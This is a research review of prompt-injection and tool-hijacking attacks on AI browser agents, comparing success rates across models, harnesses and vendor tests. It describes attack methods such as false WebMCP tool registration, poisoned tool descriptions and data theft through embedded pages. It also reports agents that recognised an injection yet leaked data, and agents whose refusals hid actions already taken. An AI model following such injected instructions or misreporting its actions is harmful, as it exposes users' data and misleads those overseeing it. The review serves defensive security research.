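Newer models have also made some fixed tests too easy to be informative. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a standard fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3 per cent of the time with no defence in place. Any defence added to that model would therefore appear almost perfect on the same test.

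Comparisons between fixed and adaptive rates also need care. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), several defences with low fixed rates had adaptive rates of up to 50 per cent. But the fixed rates cover 420 cases, while the adaptive rates cover 40 chosen from those already known to be vulnerable, so some of the increase must come from that selection.

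The success rate of an adaptive attack depends on how capable the attacker is and how many tries the test allows. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, used teams of AI agents to search for text that would make a model call an unrelated tool. A model failed a scenario if even one try succeeded. Google's Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 tries in 87 per cent of scenarios, but withstood the attacker's full allowance of up to 320 tries in only 66 per cent. Against three weaker attacking models, it withstood 150 tries in every scenario.

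An adaptive search for attacks may find nothing because the search was poor. *RAISED* (2026), a study of a training method against prompt injection, describes one such search, in which the attacking program never received a useful signal to learn from. The paper does not present that failure as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

### Replacement libraries and real browsers

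Both WebMCP studies by Lee and colleagues used a polyfill in place of Chrome's own code. In the June tests, the agent also ran in a separate program, outside a browser's full security model. They acknowledge that the attacks might work differently in browsers that support WebMCP natively. The framing results are more likely to carry over to those browsers than the hijacking results, which depend on the registration code that the polyfill replaces.

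In August, Lee and colleagues argued that their defence results are conservative because they used a polyfill, whereas a browser could protect its own functions before any page script runs. This is plausible for protecting tool ownership, but it applies less to the part of the defence in which one model inspects text for another, because that part relies on the model's judgement.

Hossen used a real browser, Chromium, but with a simulated service that had no login step and never asked the user to confirm their identity. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Shaikh and Montaruli concern MCP servers rather than web pages. In their main tests, Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safety filters that normally surround Gemini, so the success rates from those tests describe the model without the protections a finished product might add.

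## How often do leading models call manipulated tools?

The most direct evidence comes from a June 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues, who attacked agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hijacking almost always succeeded. Framing succeeded in about a third to three-fifths of runs, depending on the attack, and its success rate varied widely between models.

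Each agent worked on four tasks, which the team ranked by how much harm a diverted agent could do. In the lowest-risk task, the agent searched for articles on AI safety and saved the most relevant one to a knowledge base. In the second, it fetched a week's sales figures, wrote a summary and emailed it to the management team. The third was the online checkout, and the fourth was a graphics driver update that ended with the agent running an installer. Every task required the agent to call three legitimate tools in a fixed order.

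### Results by model

The table gives the success rate of each attack. The last column gives the share of runs in which the agent finished the user's task, averaged over the three models.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking: false tool replaces the real one during the session | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
| Hijacking: false tool takes the name before the real one registers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
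| Framing: instruction in the tool's description | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| Framing: instruction in a very long description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
| Combined attack | 78% | 35% | 70% | 61% | 85% |

Every attempt to hijack GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Flash escaped in 18 per cent of the runs where the false tool arrived during the session, but it probably did not recognise anything wrong, since the tool list gives no sign of the change. It more likely escaped because it made its first call at a different time.

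Averaged over the three attacks in the lower half of the table, the success rate was 68 per cent for Gemini, 64 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 24 per cent for Claude. Lee and colleagues mention 40 runs for Claude in one of these attacks, and the other percentages are consistent with 40 runs each. Assuming that number, GPT-5.4 followed the instruction in the description in 31 runs and Claude in 15. The exact 95 per cent intervals are about 62 to 89 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 23 to 54 per cent for Claude, so the gap between them is unlikely to be chance, at least on these four tasks. Gemini's interval, 46 to 77 per cent, overlaps both.

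The very long description ran to 1,203 words, mostly filler about compliance standards, with the instruction near the start. Claude finished the legitimate work in all 40 runs without calling the tool. Lee and colleagues call this "systematic immunity", which is a little strong, because a true call rate of up to about 9 per cent could also produce 40 runs without a call. They suggest that the padding may have made Claude less likely to call the tool. It seems to have had the same effect on GPT-5.4, whose call rate fell by more than half, while Gemini's rose by ten percentage points.

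The combined attack is harder to interpret because the paper describes it in two ways. In one passage, it replaces or pre-empts a legitimate tool and also uses a persuasive description. In the results table, it combines a description with a read-only label. Agents finished 85 per cent of tasks, which favours the second account. If the attack had displaced a legitimate tool, completion should have collapsed as it did in the two hijackings.

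The paper's averages pool the four tasks, so readers can't tell whether the agents took more care over installing a driver than over saving an article. The averages also combine a mixed group of models. Flash is Google's lighter and cheaper line, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had already appeared in benchmarks in 2025, although the paper presents all three models as state of the art. Gemini's results are weak evidence of how Google's leading model would have behaved, and they raise the average for framing. Excluding Gemini lowers the success rate of the very long description from 36 per cent to about 18.

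### Which parts of a tool definition mattered

Lee and colleagues also tested which parts of a tool definition led each model to call a false tool. They used one task and gave the tool a name that suggested an office audit log. They then changed the description, the read-only label, and the notes explaining the tool's inputs, one or two at a time.

| What the attacker altered | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
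|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 100% | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Read-only label | 60% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Notes on the inputs | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Description and read-only label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Description and notes on the inputs | 100% | 0% | 80% | 60% |

Gemini followed the notes on the inputs every time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude never did. A description that had always worked on Claude stopped working entirely when those notes were added. Adding persuasive text can therefore make a tool less convincing to some models.

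Every figure for a single model is a multiple of 20 per cent, which suggests about five runs per entry. Zero successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 52 per cent. The single task also seems to have been easy to attack, since an instruction in the description had an average success rate of 93 per cent on this task and 59 per cent across all four tasks.

The result for the read-only label needs the most caution. The label appears to succeed 87 per cent of the time in this test, but in another test in the same paper, a tool that relied on the label averaged 6 per cent, with no successes against Gemini. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the attack's signal, but the label was the same in both tests. The tool's name, its description and the range of tasks differed.

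The paper gives no call rate for the audit-log tool with a neutral description and no label. It says that this name alone could attract calls, but its neutral baseline used a different name. The row for the notes on the inputs is a partial substitute, because the tool kept the audit-log name and had no label. GPT-5.4 never called that version, and the same notes did not lower GPT-5.4's rate when the attacker combined them with a persuasive description, so the label probably did raise its rate to 60 per cent. The same reasoning does not work for Claude, which appears to have made fewer calls because of the notes, or for Gemini, which called the tool in nearly every version of the test.

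If the combined attack in the main experiment was a description plus a read-only label, adding the label raised the average only from 59 to 61 per cent. The label may lead a model to call a tool that already looks relevant, but make little difference when the tool doesn't. The 87 per cent figure can't be read as the effect of the label alone.

The evidence on names has a similar problem. The paper reports that a plausible office name, with no instruction in the description, succeeded in 39 per cent of runs (55 per cent for GPT-5.4, 50 for Claude and 12 for Gemini). Elsewhere it says that the same tool's description warned of trouble if the agent skipped the tool, so the 39 per cent may reflect both the name and the warning. The August test by Lee and colleagues gives better evidence of the name's effect because they removed the descriptions. Names that suggested a common step worked in 25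 per cent of runs, and names that suggested an essential step worked in 70 per cent.

In June, overt claims of authority led to fewer tool calls than subtle ones. When the description presented the tool as a requirement of company or industry policy, the three models called it 17 per cent of the time on average, and Claude never did. When the tool was described as a prerequisite for a later step, the average was 13 per cent, but Claude was the most susceptible, at 30 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for GPT-5.4 and none for Gemini. Claude's low rates in the main experiment therefore do not mean that it resists every kind of framing better than its rivals.

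### The effect of timing

Framing attacks worked better the earlier they began. Lee and colleagues introduced the false tool at three points in the task and reported results averaged across the models.

| When the false tool appeared | Instruction in description | Very long description | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent had read anything sensitive | 82% | 38% | 68% |
| After it had read sensitive data, before the final action | 62% | 12% | 55% |
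| Immediately before the final action | 28% | 0% | 30% |

The team included the last point as a control, expecting attacks to fail, yet two of the three still succeeded more than a quarter of the time. The middle row may matter most to an attacker, because by then the agent holds the data worth stealing. Timing also affects the headline figures, since an instruction in the description succeeded in 82 per cent of runs at the earliest point, compared with 59 per cent in the main experiment.

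The 94 per cent average for replacing a tool during the session is fragile because it depends on the replacement taking effect at the right moment, and the window for hijacking was narrow in the separate timing test. The 100 per cent result does not depend on this timing, because the false tool was already there when the session began. It is therefore the better guide to what a script that loads early could achieve.

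### Older and newer models

Lee and colleagues repeated most of the attacks on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that, on average, newer models did better against description-based framing but hardly better against hijacking. The average for an instruction in the description fell from 74 to 59 per cent, and the average for replacing a tool during the session fell from 100 to 94 per cent.

However, the averages are not directly comparable because the newer models include Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has no older counterpart. The next table leaves out Gemini and shows each company's models side by side.

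| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a tool during the session | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Taking the tool's name first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction in the description | 72% | 78% | 75% | 38% |
| Very long description | 72% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Combined attack | 72% | 78% | 75% | 35% |
| Plausible office name | 75% | 55% | 30% | 50% |
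| Claim of a policy requirement | 45% | 18% | 25% | 0% |

The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models were no better at resisting hijacking than the older ones, and the six-point fall in the average came entirely from Gemini. This strengthens the paper's argument that better models will not fix the way WebMCP registers tools.

The finding on framing is weaker than it looks because the GPT and Claude models changed in different ways. Only Claude improved against an instruction in the description, while GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 did improve against very long descriptions, office names and policy claims. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on office names, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet already fully resisted very long descriptions. The Claude comparison also spans two product lines, since Opus is a larger and more expensive model than Sonnet. The results show some improvements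 but no general trend that users could rely on.

### Benchmarks from 2025

Two 2025 benchmarks of tools hosted on MCP servers cover more models, but none released after that year. They also count different events, so their rates are not directly comparable with the WebMCP results.

Zhang and colleagues first evaluated nine models and later added GPT-5. Across the original nine, attacks succeeded 40.71 per cent of the time on average, from 19.74 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to 60.94 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1, the highest average of any model tested. Individual types of attack succeeded up to 98.75 per cent of the time. The paper's introduction gives a peak of 75.83 per cent, which matches no figure in its results tables.

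The type of attack mattered at least as much as the model. The most successful type added an unnecessary input to a tool, like the dress shop that asks for a customer's age. It worked 74 per cent of the time on average across the nine models and 98.75 per cent of the time on GPT-5. The extra input was only for the model's name, which is trivial, but the agents' readiness to fill it in would be just as useful to an attacker who wanted private data.

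GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini had almost opposite weaknesses, which a single average per model hides. GPT-5 followed instructions hidden in tool descriptions 49 per cent of the time, but followed tool results that impersonated the user less than 1 per cent of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 3 per cent for hidden instructions and 92 per cent for impersonation.

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built their attacks around 45 real MCP servers and 353 of those servers' tools. In each test, they added a tool with a poisoned description to the model's list of tools. The attack succeeded only if the model used a different, legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose, for instance by sending the user's email to the wrong address. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5 per cent, and the highest was 72.8 per cent, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

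Tampering with the inputs of a call the user had requested was the most effective method, succeeding 46.7 per cent of the time. Making the agent perform a separate action worked 26.7 per cent of the time when the trigger was a related request, and 36.7 per cent when the user's request matched the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that altered inputs are harder to detect because the call is the one the user wanted.

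Wang and colleagues recorded an attack as a failure if the model called the poisoned tool directly, because the attack was then not stealthy. Such calls made up 18.9 per cent of the failures. Lee and colleagues counted the same behaviour as a success in their June tests, so Wang and colleagues' scoring would have missed much of what those tests measured.

Outright refusals were rare in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often of the models Wang and colleagues tested, but still in less than 3 per cent of cases. When attacks failed, it was usually because the model ignored the instruction, and seldom because it had detected the attack.

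### What newer models do

No published WebMCP experiment compares models released since the middle of 2026. The August study by Lee and colleagues used one language model for all the agents in its defence tests, so it did not measure differences between models. With no defence, hostile descriptions succeeded in 69 of 80 runs and hostile tool results in 42 of 80. The descriptions succeeded in all 20 checkout runs and in 10 of the 20 driver runs. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 4 Argon did not involve altering a page's tool list.

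The closest substitute is a study of server-hosted tools by Shaikh and Montaruli, who tested 18 models in 12 agent frameworks from 22 to 24 July 2026. Several of the models are newer than those in the June WebMCP experiment. In a typical attack, a poisoned tool description contained an instruction to send a planted secret to an outside address.

| Model | Attack success rate, July 2026 |
|---|---|
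| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The result for GPT-5.5 comes from the eight frameworks that supported it. The only Google model in the study was Gemma 3 27B, which is smaller than the company's leading Gemini models. Even so, the models differed widely, with half of the attacks succeeding against Amazon Nova Pro and almost none against the newest Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 also refused openly in 223 of 530 tests, citing the poisoned description, which is a large change from the refusal rates of 2025.

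In four of the ten tests that Claude Sonnet 5 failed, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then sent the data anyway. A user or monitoring program relying only on the warning would have classed the agent as safe.

The low Claude rates can't be assumed to hold for WebMCP. Claude Opus 4.6 called a falsely described tool in 38 per cent of the June runs, and Opus 4.8 failed 1.5 per cent of the July tests, but the two experiments used very different attacks. In July, the model had to send a file of passwords to an unknown address, which is conspicuous. In June, it had to call what looked like an audit log before emailing a sales report, which is inconspicuous and something a company might really want its agents to do. The newer models may well be better at resisting this quieter attack too, but nobody has published a test of it.

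Plausibility also seemed to matter more than technical tricks in the July results. Instructions hidden in invisible characters or similar encodings never succeeded in 209 tests. A poisoned description in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance step succeeded 66 per cent of the time. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that safety training is weaker outside English, though the compliance story may also have helped the attack succeed.

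Attacks in the study's dynamic registration category succeeded only 3.8 per cent of the time. Although the category sounds like WebMCP hijacking, Shaikh and Montaruli did not change the tool list during these tests. They used descriptions that only claimed to come from dynamic registration, so the low figure does not contradict the 94 and 100 per cent that Lee and colleagues found in June.

The software around a model also affects the rate. Nine of the frameworks had overall rates between 23 and 26 per cent, but the rate for Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points among them. The smolagents framework, which presents tools to the model as code, had the highest overall rate, at 34.4 per cent. A browser agent's maker also decides how to present a page's tools, so two products using the same model could differ in how easily they are misled.

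### Does greater ability make a model more susceptible?

More capable models tended to be more vulnerable in both 2025 benchmarks. The proposed explanation is that an attack succeeds only if the model detects the attacker's instruction, interprets it correctly and makes the right tool calls, and a weak model may fail at any of these steps. If so, improving a model's capabilities could by itself increase the risk to its user.

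The best evidence comes from switching a model's reasoning mode on and off, because the model is otherwise the same. In reasoning mode, the model writes out intermediate steps before it acts. Wang and colleagues made this comparison with four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

| Size of Qwen3, in parameters | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
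| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the attack's success rate by between 22 and 35 percentage points at every model size. Zhang and colleagues also found an increase for the 8-billion-parameter version, from 47 to 57 per cent, while its completion of users' tasks rose from 51 to 65 per cent. Two teams using different attacks therefore found that reasoning made Qwen3 models easier to manipulate, but models trained to use their reasoning to check for attacks might behave differently.

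The evidence on size is much weaker. Wang and colleagues point out that the 32-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than the 8-billion one, but in their results the 14-billion model was the least vulnerable of the four, and the 235-billion model was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, attacks succeeded 27 per cent of the time against Qwen3 30B and 47 per cent of the time against the smaller Qwen3 8B.

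Comparisons between companies also do not show whether stronger models have higher rates. Wang and colleagues describe o1-mini and Phi-4 as more powerful models, but both were small for their time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest in the group, had a rate of 34.3 per cent, slightly below the average.

Zhang and colleagues measure ability by how many of the user's tasks a model completes while under attack, and they find that models with high completion rates also have high attack success rates. The design of the tests accounts for some of that relationship. In one test, the attacker adds an unnecessary input to a tool that the task requires, so the same call completes the task and carries out the attack. The two rates were identical for most models in that test, and an agent that couldn't use the tool would score zero on both.

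GPT-5 is an exception to this pattern. On average in the same study, it completed about 84 per cent of tasks, close to DeepSeek-V3.1's 86 per cent. But attacks succeeded 37 per cent of the time against GPT-5, compared with 61 per cent against DeepSeek. Many of GPT-5's failures also revealed only a model name. Without the three types of attack that sought only the name, its average attack success rate falls to about 21 per cent, close to the 17 per cent of the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B and well below the 57 per cent of GPT-4o-mini.

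The July 2026 results from Shaikh and Montaruli fit a general rule even less well. Anthropic's newer models had rates below 2 per cent, while its older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had rates above 12 per cent. Mistral's rate rose from 21.6 per cent for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7 per cent for Mistral Large 3. Shaikh and Montaruli think each company's investment in safety training is the most likely cause, but they did not measure it. Other differences between the models could contribute, but size and age cannot explain both trends.

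Low rates can also reflect a lack of ability. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 70.9 per cent in the tests by Wang and colleagues but only 3.6 per cent in those by Shaikh and Montaruli. In the later study, neither R1's rate nor Gemma 3 27B's varied across nine frameworks. The two models may have rarely managed to call tools in most of the frameworks, in which case they would have been equally bad at the user's own work. Each model's completion rate without an attack would show whether this is so.

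More capable models therefore seem more susceptible, other things being equal, but training against manipulation can more than offset this. This applies to framing and other attacks that depend on the model's judgement, but not to hijacking, where the false tool can look identical to the real one even to a model as resistant as Claude Fable 5.

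## Do the laboratory results hold for real browser products?

The weakness found in the laboratory also exists in finished browser products, but laboratory success rates are a poor guide to how often attacks on those products would work. Researchers have used hostile pages to steal data through a publicly available browser agent, but Anthropic reports attack success rates close to zero for several recent models with all safeguards switched on. The companies test with hostile text in pages, emails and files, and their descriptions of these tests don't mention pages that alter the agent's tools.

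### From a test page to a product

In the June WebMCP experiment, Lee and colleagues used a replacement library and ran the agent outside a browser's full security model. A shipped browser's own code controls when a tool enters the list, and the browser's maker can add a filter for hostile instructions, a check on each action, or a consent prompt.

Without these safeguards, the attacks probably succeeded more often in the tests than they would against a product. But an agent in daily use can have access to signed-in accounts, other tabs and a memory of earlier conversations, so a successful attack could expose more than the data in one test task.

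The defence results need similar caution. The two defences that stopped all data from leaving in June were partly simulated, because Lee and colleagues checked each tool's origin in the program that connected the agent to the page, not in the browser. They did not measure the overhead of such checks in a working product. They also ran no user study, so the experiment doesn't show whether a customer would notice a framing attack that leaves the purchase intact.

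### Seven browser agents and the same-origin policy

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined how far browser agents can carry data between sites that the same-origin policy keeps apart. The University of Washington researchers tested seven products in late January and early February 2026. They built test websites, questioned each agent about them by hand, and recorded what it read, what it did on the page and what it remembered afterwards. They tested OpenAI's Atlas browser with and without Agent Mode, which lets it act on pages.

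| Product | Reads embedded pages from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Reads masked passwords | Types text when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in its Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
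| Atlas without Agent Mode | No | Through chat memory | No | With permission |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The agents in the first four rows can both read another site's content and type it into a page that an attacker controls, which is a dangerous combination.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner succeeded in stealing data in one product, Atlas in Agent Mode. In one version of the attack, a page obtained content from another site's page embedded in it, and in the other, the embedded page obtained content from the page around it. The second version is the more realistic threat, because sites with private data often block other sites from embedding them, while many ordinary sites embed advertisements. Chrome's rules for embedded WebMCP tools would not prevent such theft, since the attacker doesn't need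 to register a tool.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same attack, but the researchers found no prompt injection that worked on them. They tried only simple ones because developing better attacks was not their aim. The study therefore does not show that data could be stolen through these products, but it does show that the separation between sites depends on how well the model resists hostile text. Previously, the browser enforced that separation with a fixed rule.

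An attacker who got past the model's defenses could also have the agent submit a form on another site. Claude for Chrome carried the greatest risk of this because it could run its own scripts in any page. The researchers confirmed that it could by asking it directly, without an injection.

Chat memory creates a risk even without injection. Late in the study, Comet answered a question by combining facts from pages it had visited earlier. If one of those pages had been a phishing site with a false telephone number for the user's bank, the agent might later have repeated the number without connecting it to that site.

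All the vendors had more than 60 days' notice before the paper appeared. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the paper calls thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. That reason is hard to reconcile with the paper, which describes the Atlas demonstration as a full proof of concept. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the researchers finished writing.

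These products change quickly. Gemini gained the ability to type into pages in late January, after the researchers had begun their experiments. The paper recommends that users avoid such browsers for now. The summary Roesner and Kohlbrenner updated in April 2026 is milder. It advises caution in general, and especially with Claude for Chrome.

### Old web attacks in a new form

The security company Trail of Bits put more work into its attacks and had more success. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026) divides a browser agent's surroundings into four zones that should be separate: the conversation, the servers that run the model, the websites the user visits, and the rest of the internet. The agent's tools move data between these zones with too few checks. If hostile text and private data can both enter the conversation, and the agent can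 send requests out, an attacker can steal the data.

In its tests, agents repeated false statements, logged the user into an account that the attacker controlled, and revealed personal data from a service where the user had signed in. In one case, the attacker only had to send the user a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary, the agent gave away contact names or parts of other messages. Instagram is a legitimate site, so avoiding suspicious websites would not have protected the user.

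Trail of Bits compares these attacks to cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery, which web developers spent years learning to prevent. In the first, an attacker's code runs inside a trusted page. In the second, one site makes the browser send a request to another site with the user's login attached. Browser agents bring back both problems in a new form because they may treat page text as instructions and they reuse the user's cookies.

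Trail of Bits found that it could usually get around the agents' built-in restraints, whereas most of the simple attempts by Roesner and Kohlbrenner failed. The company's extra effort probably explains much of the difference, but this can't be confirmed because it gives no success rates and does not name the products, whose vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. Users therefore can't tell whether their browser was among those affected or whether its maker has fixed the faults.

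Many of these browsers were also weeks or months behind on security updates to Chromium, the open-source browser they are built on. An attacker who misled the agent might then exploit a known flaw in the browser itself.

### The companies' own figures

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports two tests of resistance to prompt injection. The company retired the first after no attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5, even without added safeguards. The current test uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their faults. Its rates leave out attacks that never reached the model, for instance because the agent didn't open the page with the hostile text.

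| Model | Added safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Probes, as of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 | Probes and action classifier | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Probes and action classifier | 0.3% |

The probes scan tool output for signs of an attack. The classifier compares each action with the user's request before the action runs. Opus 5 without safeguards did far better than Opus 4.5 with probes, so most of the improvement came from the model itself. Anthropic says the few attacks that still succeeded were in low-severity scenarios.

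The post does not give the number of attacks in the test or the number of attempts the attacker had, so readers can't work out how far above zero the true rates might be. The Decoder reports a separate result from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, in which no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent observation, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the attack success rate runs from zero to 2.8 per cent.

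The table does not cover Anthropic's newest model, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November. That model's system card has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to the announcement, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse. If that was also true of version 5, the gap between 0.3 per cent and zero in the table may be due to chance.

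A low attack success rate can become outdated when attackers improve. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a success rate of about 1 per cent against its browser extension, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Anthropic said the test used an automated attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. The strongest safeguards from that month let through 16.7 per cent of the newer attacks. The tests differ in settings and grading, so the comparison is rough, but the increase is too large to ignore.

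The number of attempts can matter just as much. VentureBeat reported a test from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in which the agent operated a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it reached 57.1 per cent by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, the rate would reach about 86 per cent after ten attempts (1 − 0.822¹⁰ ≈ 0.86). The much slower rise suggests that some scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard, in which case the average for a single attempt describes neither group well.

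The Decoder reports that attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8, in a test by the security company Gray Swan. The test was not specific to browsers.

OpenAI's figures also cover more than browsers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the results of a 3 August 2026 update for the three versions of GPT-5.6. Instructions hidden in content succeeded in 3.77 per cent of attempts against Sol, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna. The published averages do not separate web pages from emails, uploaded files or tool responses. Hostile instructions that came directly from the user's side of the conversation succeeded against Sol only about 0.05 per cent of the time.

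OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and reports in its safety overview that the model handles harmful requests more safely than Sol. However, resisting a harmful request from a user is different from resisting a hostile page. In an earlier post on Atlas, OpenAI called prompt injection an open challenge for agent security.

For Google, the closest comparison is a test by Kurakin and colleagues, in which Gemini 4 Argon withstood every attack in 66 per cent of scenarios. However, the test did not include the filters of a finished product such as Gemini in Chrome.

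None of these test descriptions includes a page that adds or replaces the agent's tools, and a safeguard built for hostile text may not cover the tool list. Anthropic's probes scan what a tool returns, but a WebMCP description reaches the model before it calls any tool. The action classifier might stop an unexpected call to an audit log, but it would be less likely to stop a call to a fake checkout tool with the expected name, because that call would match the user's request.

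### Is it the model or the software around it?

A harness is the software that connects a model to the browser. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) combined six open-source harness configurations with seven models and ran 505 attack tasks on them. Each task had a harmless version that required the same interaction. A failed attack counted as resistance only if the agent could complete the harmless version, so that agents unable to perform the interaction were not counted as secure.

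Overall, 32.55 per cent of attacks succeeded. Average success rates ranged from 20 to 42 per cent across harnesses and from 23 to 42 per cent across models, so the harness seems to matter about as much as the model. But which matters more depends on the type of attack.

| Type of attack | Range across harnesses | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request from the user | 8.5% to 43.5% | 3.3% to 57.9% |
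| Instructions hidden in the page | 8.0% to 49.4% | 27.8% to 37.6% |
| Deceptive page design | 23.0% to 54.4% | 22.6% to 46.6% |

For instructions hidden in a page, the case closest to WebMCP framing, the averages varied by about 41 percentage points between harnesses but only 10 between models. The model mattered most when the user made the harmful request. Claude Opus 4.5 complied with about 3 per cent of harmful requests but followed 36 per cent of hidden instructions, so a model that refuses most harmful requests from users may still follow instructions hidden in a page.

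In the July study of server-hosted tools by Shaikh and Montaruli, by contrast, success rates varied far more between models than between most frameworks. Two differences may explain the conflict. Wu and colleagues tested their harnesses with no model newer than GPT-5.2, so their comparison leaves out the more resistant models of 2026. Web harnesses also differ in how they present a page, whereas many tool frameworks may pass on much the same descriptions. Neither study tested WebMCP, which involves both pages and tools.

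An update to the harness can change the risk even when the model stays the same. Hidden instructions succeeded 8 per cent of the time against Skyvern 1.0, an open-source web agent, and 40 per cent against Skyvern 2.0. The newer version was also the best of the six at completing interactions, so a developer who looked only at usefulness would have considered it an improvement.

Some of the attack pages in the study contained no hostile text. One had a credit-card field in a form for choosing courses, and an agent might fill it in because it seemed to be part of the task. Agents using the SeeAct harness acted unsafely in 50 per cent of tests on such pages, compared with 49 per cent on pages with explicit attack text. The dress shop's search tool works the same way when it asks for a customer's age. A filter that searches for hostile instructions would find none in the form or the tool.

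Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial systems with the models their makers supply. Hidden instructions succeeded 16.7 per cent of the time against Claude Computer Use, running on Haiku 4.5, and 14.3 per cent against Gemini Computer Use, running on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Deceptive design worked more often, succeeding 22.1 per cent of the time against Claude and 25.5 per cent against Gemini. These rates are far above those in Anthropic's post, but Wu and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's smaller models in a different product from Claude in Chrome.

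*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, May 2026), a broader study, suggests that tools may be a more effective route for attackers than page text. It tested agents in more than 50 simulated services, including copies of Gmail and PayPal, using an automated attacker to develop the attacks. When an outsider attacked an honest user's task, the attack success rate ranged from 25.2 per cent for Claude Code to 55.7 per cent for agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit. The agents ran on different models, so these figures cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

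Attacks through tools, or through skills (packaged instructions that an agent loads for a type of job), succeeded more often than attacks through content such as emails. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents treat such content as coming from outside but trust their tools as part of their own equipment. WebMCP blurs that distinction because the page supplies the tools. If agents trust these tools as much as others, tests that use only page text will underestimate the danger. Agents are not inevitably this vulnerable, however. OpenClaw resisted tool attacks much better than agents built with Google's or OpenAI's development kits.

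Agents in the simulated financial and shopping services often ignored even obvious instructions in tool descriptions, apparently because the setting was sensitive. In the August WebMCP tests, by contrast, checkout was the easiest task to divert, perhaps because being cautious about payments doesn't help much when a false tool offers to do what the user wanted.

Agents built with Google's and OpenAI's kits also frequently carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. Chen and colleagues think this happens because the agents call several tools at once, before considering what each call will do. A user who saw only the refusal would wrongly think the agent had not carried out the action.

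### Incidents and repairs

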